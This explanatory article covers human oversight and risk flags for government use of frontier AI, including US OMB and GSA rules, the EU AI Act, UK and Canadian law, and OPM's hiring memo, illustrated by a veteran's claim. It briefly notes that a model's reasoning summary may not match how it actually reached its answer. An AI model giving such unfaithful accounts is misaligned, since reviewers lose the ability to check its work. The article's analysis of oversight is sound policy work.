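# Human oversight and risk flags when governments use frontier AI models

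## What is human oversight of a government's AI system, and what is a risk flag?

Human oversight of an AI system covers the ways people monitor the system, check its output, intervene and overrule it, roughly as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines the term. In government, it usually means that an official reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it. The system is increasingly a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, supplied by a private developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Few offices have enough staff to study every output closely, so many add risk flags, which mark particular items for extra attention. Oversight with risk flags protects the public only if the official notices the model's mistakes, which depends on what the official can see, how much time they have and which items are flagged.

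### One claim through one office

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the largest federal disability programmes. It paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Suppose a veteran claims compensation for a knee injury from their service. The file holds 600 pages of service records, hospital notes and examination reports, and somebody has to find the dozen relevant to the claim.

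Software at VA already does part of this. According to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, a system called Automated Decision Support sorts through the evidence and compiles a summary sheet, and a claims processor then decides the veteran's disability rating. The system is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that work such as gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, so it makes sense that VA automated that part first. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) lists two more tools that were still in development or being purchased at the time, a summarisation tool for ratings and an "agentic" tool that indexes the evidence in veterans' electronic folders.

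If a frontier model reads the file, the knee claim might go like this. The model writes a two-page summary. A separate program marks the file as suspicious because the examination form closely resembles forms other claimants sent in. It also marks one sentence of the summary because no page in the file supports its date. An official reads the summary, opens as much of the file as time allows, and grants or refuses the claim. The veteran gets a letter and can appeal, in which case another official looks at the claim again.

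People can check the system at several points in that process. Before the office starts using the tool, staff can test it on old claims whose correct outcomes they know. The official can compare the summary with the pages it is based on and check whether the suspicion about the form has any basis. On appeal, a second official can read the file without seeing the summary. A manager can also review thousands of decisions together, which may reveal faults that are hard to notice in a single claim, such as a model regularly leaving out hearing tests.

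These checks don't catch the same mistakes. An appeal helps only a claimant who lost something, suspects an error and contests it. If a faulty summary made the knee look worse than it is, nobody will appeal. The first official's check is therefore especially important. The literature on oversight calls this official the reviewer, meaning the person who checks an AI output and accepts, changes or rejects it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that reviewers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained in how AI systems fail. A claims processor is a subject expert who knows what a knee claim needs but may know very little about how language models fail.

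VA officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors. Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some VA employees were seeing incorrect information from the claims software (Robles, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026).

### In the loop and on the loop

The knee claim has a human in the loop because nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The office could instead have a human on the loop, with the system granting simple claims by itself while an official watches the decisions and can stop them. Some writers add another category, but they disagree about what it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting, uses "out of the loop" for systems such as collision detection,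 where people react too slowly to help.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest arrangement, and it becomes rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Monitoring the system as it works preserves speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall performance scales well but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three according to the stakes. A benefits office could follow this advice by letting the system handle address changes under supervision while requiring an official to approve any refusal, or any claim above a certain sum.

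Approving every item takes staff time, and some officials say they no longer have the staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). He wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring, which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. In IT security, the tools act on networks rather than on people's pensions, but the staffing argument would apply equally to a claims office.

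An agency that promises a human in the loop can mean several things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase to separate traditions that have since been conflated. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a grave action. In machine learning, the human's corrections help to train the model. A claims processor who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day might fill the machine learning role while doing little to fill the other two.

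### The developer and the agency

The official who decides the knee claim works for VA, and VA, not the model's developer, is accountable for the decision. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model will refuse and releases new versions. VA picks the task, connects the model to the files, writes the instructions and appoints the reviewers.

Often a contractor works between the agency and the model's developer, building the tool around the model. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the annual inventory in which US agencies list their uses of AI. Most entries do not disclose who developed the tool. Among the more than 1,600 that do, contractors helped develop about 63% of the tools, and 72% of those in full deployment. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House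 Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to list AI that third parties developed for them as well as AI they developed themselves.

The split makes checking harder because each side lacks information that a good check needs. VA has the claims and eventually learns which decisions were wrong, but it can't see how the developer trained the model. The developer knows the model but usually doesn't know the outcome of the veteran's claim.

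A government and the company that supplies its AI model can also disagree about what the model may do. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to drop the company, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

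### Reviewing a score and reviewing a text

Government offices used automated risk scores long before they had language models. A single-purpose score estimates one thing, such as how likely a claim is to contain an error, from a fixed list of inputs. The agency can compare past scores with actual outcomes to work out how often the score misleads. The reviewer can also consider information about the claimant that is not among the inputs.

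A general-purpose model takes in whatever text the user supplies and produces new text. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) distinguishes generative AI from other types of AI by its ability to create novel content. The two-page summary of the knee claim might contain forty separate statements, any of which could be false, and it leaves out nearly all of the file. No single error rate describes the model, because the same model may summarise medical notes and draft refusal letters, and be much better at one than at the other.

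*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that the principle of human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks when the tool is a general-purpose model. A narrow tool does a technical task, and the officer judges whether the result makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model does the analysis that the officer would otherwise do. To check it properly, the officer needs the time and expertise that the model was supposed to save, so an agency cannot have both the full saving and the full safeguard.

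That seems too strong for some of the work, since checking a task can take much less effort than doing it. If the summary of the knee claim gives a page number for each of its forty statements, the official can look them all up without reading 600 pages. But this only checks what the summary contains. If the model left out a surgeon's note from 2009 that links the knee to a fall during training, the official will find it only by reading the file or searching it some other way. The paper's argument is strongest for omissions of this kind.

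### Four kinds of risk flag

People use the word "flag" for marks that have little in common, so it helps to keep four kinds apart.

A use-case flag puts a whole application of AI under stricter rules. US federal policy has one called "high-impact", which agencies applied to 445 of their AI uses in 2025. Someone at the agency applies the flag to the tool itself, so it carries no information about any particular veteran.

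A case flag marks a person, claim or file that a system rates as risky. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) plans a tool that would scan more than a million disability questionnaires for signs of fabrication, according to MyBaseGuide's *VA’s Review of Over 1 Million Disability Claims Sparks Concern*. The problems it finds could force a veteran to take a new medical exam and could affect their payments.

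An output flag marks a model's answer that may be wrong and should go to a reviewer. The mark on the unsupported date in the knee summary is an output flag.

A request flag marks a user's request or an agent's action as possibly dangerous or forbidden. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task through a series of actions. If an agent in the claims office tried to send the veteran's medical records to an address outside VA, a request flag could hold the message until someone had looked at it. Finding a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one is difficult, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out for on-the-loop monitoring generally.

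Mixing up the kinds of flag can hurt people. The knee claim has one flag on the file, which is a reason to look harder at the veteran's evidence, and another on a sentence of the summary, which is a reason to look harder at the model. An official who sees only an unexplained red symbol beside the claim may well hold the model's mistake against the veteran.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not point it out (an error of omission). In the knee claim, the official makes an error of commission by copying the wrong date from the summary into the decision, and an error of omission by not looking for the surgeon's note because the summary did not mention it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links both errors to a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues,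 in which people followed automated advice that they would not have come up with themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was there.

A flag on the incorrect date works against the first form by giving the official a reason to distrust the date. But flagging may make the second form worse, because an official who has learned to expect problems to be flagged has less reason to read the unflagged pages.

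### How much AI the US government uses

US federal agencies reported 3,611 individual uses of AI for 2025, in an inventory that OMB published in April 2026. Government Executive puts the increase from 2024 at 105% and Brookings puts it at 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757, while Brookings's percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that no major change in actual use caused the increase (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

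Many of the reported uses were not yet in regular service. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses for which the inventory gives a stage were in pilot or earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses, about half the total, as "deployed or piloted". That sounds more advanced mainly because it groups pilots with deployed uses, while the Brookings figure groups them with earlier stages.

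The inventory is a poor guide to how much officials rely on frontier models. It leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB also lets agencies report common commercial uses collectively, including typical chatbot tasks such as writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and writing computer code. A chatbot with thousands of daily users can therefore count for less in the inventory than a pilot with one small team. Remarks by Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, give a better idea of the models' reach. He said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported.

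Governments have since begun using current frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), published in October, about 500 federal, state and local bodies were using Claude, and use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic says these agencies' work with Claude includes handling backlogs, records and forms, and modernising old code.

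## What do laws and government rules require of the human overseer?

In the United States, the main rules on human oversight are a White House memorandum and a contract clause. The European Union has a regulation, the United Kingdom a data protection statute, and Canada a directive to its own departments. All call for a person who can step in when a system gets something wrong, and most address that person's training. None sets how long the person must spend on a case or what share of the system's errors they should catch.

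### The seven minimum practices in US policy

Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest part applies to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that every high-impact use followed seven minimum practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency has to stop it safely.

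1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the AI in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and plans for the risks. An agency that can't see the model's code or data, which is normal with a frontier model, may query the service and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back.
2. **An impact assessment.** This covers the purpose of the AI, the quality of the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
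3. **Ongoing monitoring.** The agency tests the AI and has people review it periodically, "where feasible", to find harm, faults and changes in the system after deployment.
4. **Training.** Operators get periodic training on the particular system they use, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. **Human oversight.** The agency ensures "oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when practicable.
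6. **Remedies or appeals.** People affected by a decision can get a timely human review and appeal, "when appropriate".
7. **Feedback.** Staff who use the AI and members of the public can comment on it, where appropriate, and the agency uses the comments in its decisions about the AI.

The periodic human review in the third practice covers a use of AI as a whole, such as the tool that summarises disability claims. It does not require a person to look at every summary. None of the seven practices explicitly requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so M-25-21 does not require a human in the loop for all high-impact AI. An agency could decide that a human on the loop is "suitable", or that only some kinds of decision need approval.

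A fail-safe is a mechanism that limits the damage when something goes wrong. In the claims office, a rule could send a claim to manual processing whenever the model cannot read part of the file. OMB asks for a fail-safe only when it is "practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so how much protection an agency adds can depend on what it already does. The memorandum's only example concerns a different problem, in which an AI safety mechanism may have to act too quickly to prevent harm for a person to approve it first. The agency may then let the mechanism act alone, but it must still work out what oversight and accountability such a system needs.

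An agency can extend its existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI. That suits VA, where veterans could contest decisions long before software was used to process their files. But M-25-21 does not require the second official to work without the AI summary, or even to know that there was one. If the model left out the surgeon's note and the second official starts from the same summary, that official may well repeat the mistake.

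The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, according to one of its footnotes. A veteran who never got a human review would have to base a complaint on another law, such as the statutes that govern VA appeals.

### What the memorandum leaves undefined

Suppose VA gives an official five minutes to review the knee claim. The file has 600 pages, so checking the summary against all of it would mean reading two pages a second. The official could look up a few dates at most. M-25-21 sets no minimum review time and no caseload limit, so an office that allowed five minutes would fit its wording about as well as one that allowed two hours.

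It also doesn't require agencies to find out whether their reviewers notice errors. The testing before deployment is of the AI. The closest requirement to testing the human is the fourth practice, under which agencies must ensure "training, assessment, and oversight" for operators. An agency could interpret "assessment" to include placing known mistakes among real summaries and counting how many the officials find, or it could interpret it as a quiz at the end of an online course.

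The OMB memorandum is just as vague about authority. "Intervention" suggests that somebody can overrule the system, but OMB does not say that the official handling the claim may reject an output, or that managers must not hold a rejection against the official when they assess speed. The memorandum spells out powers only at higher levels. The agency must be ready to stop using AI that performs badly, and its Chief AI Officer, the senior official in charge of AI, can decide at any time that a use is high-impact.

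A decent argument for leaving some of this open is that the same memorandum covers a tool that drafts benefit letters and one that monitors a dam, and no single review time would suit both. OMB also calls the practices an initial baseline and encourages agencies to add their own. But the variety of the work doesn't explain why there is no duty to measure how often reviewers catch errors, since that would make sense for nearly any job in which people review AI output.

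### Waivers, pilots and national security

An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific high-impact AI application, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate that decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

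This leaves a somewhat useful paper trail, but the official who grants the waiver has a stake in the project. OMB gives the Chief AI Officer the job to "champion their agency's AI goals", so the same official promotes AI and decides when to waive its safeguards.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of months or people. Because so many federal uses are still in pilot or earlier stages, the exemption might cover many tools, although only the high-impact ones need it. A pilot that decides real claims can harm each claimant as much as a finished system can.

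M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, these systems include those for intelligence work, for commanding military forces and for weapons, but not those for routine administration such as payroll and personnel management. A Pentagon tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs can therefore fall under the seven practices, while a targeting tool does not. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices at all, though OMB encourages them to. For military and intelligence uses, the memorandum refers to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

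### What the 2024 rules asked for

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The older rules show that some of the vagueness in the current rules was deliberate.

M-24-10 required a human review of each covered use at least once a year and after any significant change, with new tests of how well the AI performed in practice. Someone not directly involved in developing or operating the system had to take part in the review. The 2025 version calls for "periodic" human review instead of setting a yearly minimum. M-24-10 also required training to combat "human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)", while the current training requirement mentions only interpreting and acting on the output and managing the risks.

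In 2024, agencies had to identify decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without additional human oversight. They also had to provide a fail-safe wherever immediate human intervention was not "practicable". M-25-21 requires the fail-safe itself only "when practicable".

The earlier rules also gave people more ways to reach a human when AI affected their rights. The agency had to tell them when its use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as a refusal of benefits, and, where practicable, let them opt out and deal with a person instead. The seven current practices include neither duty. The loss of notice probably matters more for oversight, because a veteran who doesn't know that a model summarised their file has no reason to suspect that the summary left something out.

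M-24-10 also had loopholes. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used only to detect fraud, and the Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out requirement if it would cause undue hardship. The practices set no review time or target for catching errors.

### What a vendor must tell the agency

An official who reviews a frontier model's work needs information that only the vendor has, such as when the model changed. M-25-21 places its duties on agencies, so the vendor's duties must come from the contract. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, issued a standard clause for contracts that supply large language models.

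GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", which takes effect as policy immediately and lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation. The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools that have a language model as a material feature and take in or produce government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't cover a model that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

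The vendor's duty to report changes is probably the most useful one for a reviewer. The vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's guardrails, or makes its output less accurate. VA could then retest the summary tool before continuing to rely on it. But the office might decide a week's worth of claims with the worse model before the notice arrives. The vendor also has to detect the deterioration and judge it material. An update that makes the model better at most things but worse at reading old handwritten medical notes might never lead to a notice, since the vendor may not have tested for that.

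The clause also requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to have the model put accuracy first, and it includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In the knee claim, the summary could then include a remark that two pages give different dates for the injury, which would work as a simple output flag. This duty does little about mistakes the model states with full confidence, and Will reports no requirement on how often such warnings must be right.

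The government keeps the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the performance problem. The power to suspend belongs to the government as the customer and doesn't give the claims processor the authority to stop the system.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes two more duties for contractors. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and they must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. Will (2026) explains in *'Hallelujah'* that contractors must also provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". Those principles come from a 2025 executive order on which models agencies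 may buy, so the documents may be more useful to a reviewer for judging political neutrality than for judging how often the model omits information from a medical file.

Earlier drafts covered more of the model's workings. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the March draft would have required summaries of the system's intermediate steps, information retrieval methods and rationale so that people could oversee it. Parker Poe (2026), another law firm, lists "human-oversight and traceability tools" among the contents of the June draft. Contractors objected. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, argued that many of them resell or build on somebody else's model and cannot make its developer disclose intermediate steps. Will's account of the final clause mentions no such duty but does not report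 its removal either, and GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes.

The contractors have a point about who holds the information, but seeing it would help the official. A list of the pages retrieved would show at once that the model never opened the 2009 surgical records. A summary of the model's reasoning is less dependable, because the model could produce a plausible account that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

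### What the EU overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 sets out what the provider must build for the overseer, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must appoint. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely through a list of uses in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, and various uses in policing, migration, courts and recruitment.

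Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
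- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This list is much more specific than M-25-21. It explicitly allows the overseer to disregard an output "in any particular situation", a power the US practices leave implicit. A European official handling a claim like the veteran's could set the summary aside and read the file. The list also has a separate item on automation bias, which was removed from the US practices in 2025.

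Still, an official can have all five abilities that Article 14 requires and use none of them. The article doesn't require the overseer to detect a given share of anomalies. Being "aware" of automation bias is also an odd standard, since a person can know that people over-trust software and keep doing it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include time, though the Article does not mention minutes or caseloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatically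 generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. If the system records which pages officials open, a manager could use the logs to check whether they ever opened the source pages for a summary.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The US minimum practices no longer require agencies to give a similar notice.

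The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second official who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement where it considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas in which governments have most reason to use such systems.

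With a frontier model, it can be unclear who the provider is. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. A benefits office that started using an ordinary chatbot to evaluate claims could therefore be responsible for the design duties of Article 14 as well as the staffing duties of Article 26, without being able to change the model.

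The Act leaves out AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it.

### When the EU duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act were originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI that is a safety component of regulated products such as medical devices, the date becomes 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were running late.

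Public authorities may have longer to comply for systems they already use. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office could run an old system for several years before anyone had to meet Article 14, whereas US agencies have had to meet their vaguer standard since April 2026.

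### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's. Its main rule is in data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest it, and obtain human intervention.

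Under the law, a decision does not count as solely automated if a human is meaningfully involved while it is being made. Otherwise, the person affected can ask for human involvement afterwards.

The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

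The rule is stricter for sensitive data, including health information. An organisation may not use solely automated means to make a significant decision based even partly on such data, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a narrow set of legal conditions. A UK version of the knee claim would rest almost entirely on medical records, so the office might not be allowed to decide it this way unless the official's involvement was meaningful.

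Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had set out in more detail what it expected of reviewers. In AI guidance it revised in March 2023, the regulator said that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must be actively involved and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account.

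Of these standards, this one comes closest to describing an actual review. It is also hard to meet with a language model, since "all available input data" for the knee claim means all 600 pages. An office could try to argue that reading the summary is a fair way to consider the data, but it would be assuming that the summary is accurate, which is what the official is supposed to check.

### Canada's graded duties

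Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, makes the human's role depend on the system's likely effects. It applies to federal systems that make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, so it can cover software that only helps an official decide. It does not apply to national security systems. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are likely to be.

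At Levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the department must define when people take part in the process, and a human must make the final decision. For training, Level II requires documentation on how the system works, Level III adds compulsory courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. At every level, the department must tell clients how they can challenge a decision.

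The levels let departments concentrate their reviewers on decisions that are hard to undo, which is roughly the layered approach that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. But departments use a questionnaire to rate their own systems. A system rated Level II instead of Level III doesn't need a human to make the final decision, and because human review costs money, departments have some reason to prefer the lower rating. Even at Level IV, an official who only glances at the model's recommendation before signing a refusal has formally made the final decision.

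### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must review | When | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21, high-impact AI | Trained operators; a person for reviews and appeals | At no fixed point in a decision; the use as a whole gets periodic review | "Intervention", which the memorandum doesn't define |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use; for Annex III uses, from 2 December 2027 at the latest | Disregard, override or reverse an output; halt the system |
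| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two competent people, separately | Before anyone acts on a match, with possible exceptions for police, migration, borders and asylum | Confirm the match or withhold confirmation |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person whose involvement is meaningful | During the decision, or afterwards at the affected person's request if it was solely automated | Authority to go against the recommendation, under the regulator's guidance |
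| Canada, Levels I and II | Nobody, before the decision | Afterwards, if the client challenges it | Those of the existing appeal or complaint process |
| Canada, Levels III and IV | A human decision-maker | At defined points and at the final decision | Makes the final decision |

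## When does an official's review exempt a system from the rules?

US agencies have to follow OMB's seven minimum practices only for uses of AI that they label high-impact. An agency can decide that a tool doesn't need this label because an official makes the real decision, so human review can become a reason to skip the other safeguards.

### How a use gets the label, and how it loses it

In M-25-21, OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something important, such as a person's civil rights, health, job prospects or access to government services. OMB also presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including law-enforcement risk assessments of people, screening of visa applicants, pre-employment screening, decisions on federal benefits and the detection of benefit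 fraud. A model that summarises the evidence for a veteran's knee claim would fall under the benefits category.

An agency can rebut the presumption by having an "appropriate agency official" determine in writing that the use does not meet the definition and notify the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve the determination but can revisit it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of the determination with its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

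A determination exempts a system from all seven practices, yet it is easier to get than a waiver. The Chief AI Officer has to grant a waiver personally, and it covers only the practices it names.

OMB gives two hints about whether an official's review justifies such a determination. It says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a signature at the end of the process is not enough. But under footnote 27, AI can be part of a process in a presumed category without being high-impact if its output is not in fact a principal basis for the decision.

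The two statements are compatible, since a person can be present without relying on their own judgment, but they are hard to apply. Suppose the official in the knee claim reads the two-page summary, looks up a dozen of the 600 pages and grants the claim. The summary seems to be a principal basis for the decision, because the model chose nearly all the facts the official saw, although the agency could say that the medical evidence justified the decision. OMB also wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the", which suggests that a decision can rest on both the official's judgment and the AI's output.

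Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell". She thinks it would be easier to decide whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is clearer, but it would also extend the seven practices to many minor tools, such as a search box that finds the right file.

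### The hiring memo of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the most detailed official reading of the principal-basis test. Its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which director Scott Kupor sent to agency heads on 27 August, concludes that several common uses are generally not high-impact. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it.

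OPM describes its test as "functional, not formal", meaning that the agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice ratify the output without reviewing the underlying record, the output is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedures.

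The conditions vary with the task. An AI tool that scores job candidates avoids the "high-impact" label only if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If the AI is the sole scorer and nobody can review how it reached the score, OPM would label it high-impact even if a human certifies the result.

OPM also sets two sensible conditions for tools that check a candidate's file before a final job offer. If a flag would remove the candidate, someone must verify it against the source documents. The absence of a flag cannot replace an official's required certification. The second condition is meant to prevent errors of omission.

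### The same résumés in two offices

Suppose an agency gets 900 applications for a budget analyst job that requires a year of specialised experience. A frontier model reads every application, extracts the relevant lines and proposes which applicants to reject.

In one office, an official reads each application in full and records a reason that cites the résumé. When the model proposes rejecting a woman who never held a job with "budget" in the title, the official notices that she managed the money for a large grant programme and keeps her in. Under the memo, this use is typically not high-impact, because the résumé and the official's judgment justify the result.

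In another office, the official gets the same proposals from the same model, scrolls through the list, pastes the model's reasons into the files and signs, and the woman is excluded. OPM would treat this use as high-impact because the official's recorded reason merely restates the model's.

The careful review takes 150 hours at ten minutes per application, while the other review takes five hours at 20 seconds each. So the office with the exemption saves little time at this step, and the office that saves a lot should be following the seven practices. An agency that reports both a huge time saving and an exemption is probably wrong about one of them.

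Most officials will fall somewhere in between, perhaps reading the model's summary and then skimming the résumé to confirm it. OPM wants agencies to ensure that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents themselves. The obvious test is to have officials decide some applications without seeing the AI's output and compare the results, but OPM doesn't require this. It does make "sampling and quality assurance" a condition for résumé screening, with particular attention to rejections. That checks whether the model's output is accurate enough to rely on, but it may not show whether the official would have caught the mistakes.

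### Speed and the objection to it

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, explained the reasons for the memo in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He wrote that agencies were being "overly cautious" and treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. An HR employee who tries something new risks accusations of misusing AI, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and some applicants take another job while they wait. Starr argues that the job requirements and the résumé determine whether someone is qualified, so AI that highlights the relevant lines does not become the basis of the decision "when the official considers the whole package".

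The Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, is less comfortable with this. Its analyst Quinn Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still be exempt from the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). One example Anex-Ries gave was applicant evaluation, where an AI can summarise and recommend candidates without anyone having to test it under the minimum practices.

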